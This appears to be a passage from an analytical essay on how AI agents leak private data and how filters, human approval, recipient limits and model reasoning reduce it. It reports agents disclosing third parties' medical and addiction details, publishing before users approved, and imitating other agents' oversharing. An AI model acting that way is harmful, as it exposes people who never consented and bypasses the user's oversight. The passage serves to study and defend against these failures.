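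A filter that uses a language model can take the recipient into account, but it also needs information about what the recipient already knows. In PrivacyBench, an agent wrote "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money. The phrase is vague to most people, but the hospital could look up the patient's records. Covert leakage also gets past such filters. Comparing the message with what the user supplied, as in the check on web forms, doesn't help with a medical summary, because the user has supplied all the information.

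A filter's effect also depends on where it is placed. Wizwand's *Privacy Leakage Analysis on AgentLeak traces* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, gives results for systems in which several agents work together. A filter on the final output cut the leakage score for that output from 27.2 to 2.9, but left the scores for messages between agents (68.8) and stored memories (46.7) unchanged because it didn't check them.

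### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop an e-mail with the wrong addressee, or a confidential file attached to a public post, but the software has to require it rather than rely on the agent to ask. In Cyberhaven's test, the agents could ask the user for permission, and a simulated user always told them to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent had never mentioned the disclosed material to the user, and in 54 of the 87 it published before the user had answered.

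The publishing tool evidently worked without an answer. Code can instead hold the message until someone approves it, and display the exact text, attachments and recipients. A description written by the agent is a poor substitute, since it may leave out the very detail that the person would have objected to. (Cyberhaven's user never refused anything, so the test can't show how many leaks an attentive person would have prevented.)

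Even someone who reads every message carefully will miss a detail that only the recipient would understand, as with the hospital, and few people will read carefully if they are asked constantly. Staab and colleagues also built a system, PrivacyFlow, that may ask the user before it acts. With GPT-5.4 it asked in 89.4% of tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3% and with Gemini 3.8 Flash in 3.1%. Counting every approved request as a success would raise GPT-5.4's share of acceptable sequences from 69.9% to 98.2%, but a language model played the user and accepted nearly everything, and a real person who did the same would add very little protection.

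### Limiting recipients, storage and queries

Code can limit who receives a message without judging its content. It might let a mail assistant reply only to people already in the conversation, or let it write drafts but not publish them. The limit has to cover every channel, because an agent can also reveal a secret in a calendar event description that all the guests can read.

Such a limit would have prevented the disclosures in Cyberhaven's test, but it would also have stopped the agent from finishing the task. It does not prevent oversharing, where the right person receives too much information. Oversharing was the most common fault in PrivacyBench, where it was the main cause of 46% to 71% of the leaks, depending on the model.

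Keeping data for less time reduces what a later failure can expose. If an assistant handles 200 e-mails a day, somebody who breaks into its logs finds 6,000 e-mails if the logs are kept for 30 days, but only 200 if they are kept for one day. Clearing the assistant's memory also leaves fewer old details that it could disclose to the wrong people. But deleting logs and memory doesn't recall messages the assistant has already sent or remove the original e-mails from the mailbox.

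Limits on the number of queries work best against outsiders who keep trying. They help less against oversharing, which often happens the first time. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of the AgentCIScope tasks on one run. Over five runs, 46.0% of the tasks leaked at least once, compared with the 86% expected if every run of every task had carried the same independent 32.5% risk. The leaks were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, most of which had already leaked in the first run.

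### How far to rely on the model's judgement

All these limits are blunt, and there is a good argument for trusting the model more. Staab and colleagues argue that no rule written in advance can fit every combination of people and circumstances. A rule against sharing medical details with an employer would block an employee from mentioning a bad back when requesting a suitable chair. A rule that allowed medical details in such requests would need another exception for when a colleague is copied in. People handle these cases by thinking about who will read the message, and a model can do that at least sometimes.

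Withholding data also makes an assistant less useful. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes finding and using internal information as both the core ability of a company's agents and the source of the risk. An assistant that can't read last month's correspondence will write worse replies, and its user may paste the correspondence into a chatbot that has no safeguards.

The best evidence for this side is that models leak less when they have to reason about disclosure step by step. In PrivacyFlow, a planning model lists each piece of data it intends to share, with its source and subject, and predicts what every recipient could infer. The system then drops details, makes them vaguer, blocks the action or asks the user, and a separate model carries out the plan. This reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80% across the six models. A plain instruction to preserve privacy,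 tested on three of them, changed the pass rate by at most 3.2 percentage points and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens. Average usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.970 to 0.942 for that model and from 0.902 to 0.716 for DeepSeek V3.2. No code enforces the plan, so the second model can still send something that the first one ruled out.

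It is less clear that models are improving without such help. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra leaked far less than most other models in AgentCIScope, but several recent models did very badly. LeadDev summarizes a study of company agents as finding that more capable models leak more. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

The harder objection concerns who pays for a mistake. Let *g* be what a message is worth to the user, *p* the chance that it improperly discloses something, and *L* the harm if it does. Sending the message is worthwhile on the whole if

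*g* > *p* × *L*

but a user who bears only a share *s* of the harm will be content whenever

*g* > *p* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose an automatic reply saves its user £2 worth of time, but one reply in a thousand reveals a colleague's illness and does the colleague £10,000 worth of harm. The expected harm is £10 per reply, five times the benefit. Because the colleague bears all of that harm, the user will reasonably think the assistant is excellent.

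Agents have disclosed sensitive data that they could see. In a trial by Staab and colleagues, an agent asked to send volunteers' details to a food bank included one volunteer's history of addiction. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents published screenshots on GitHub, some of which showed customer records. The customers had not chosen the agents and could not have approved or refused what the agents did.

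PrivacyFlow blocks high-risk disclosures about third parties however useful they would be, though it still relies on a model to recognise them. A developer can go further and decide how much to leave to the model based on whose data is at stake. The patient's summary is mostly about the patient, who can read it before it goes to the cardiologist, so it is reasonable to let the model choose what to include. But the cousin whose divorce might be mentioned in the patient's reply to her sister will never see the draft, so the software should at least hold that reply until the patient has checked the text and the full list of recipients.
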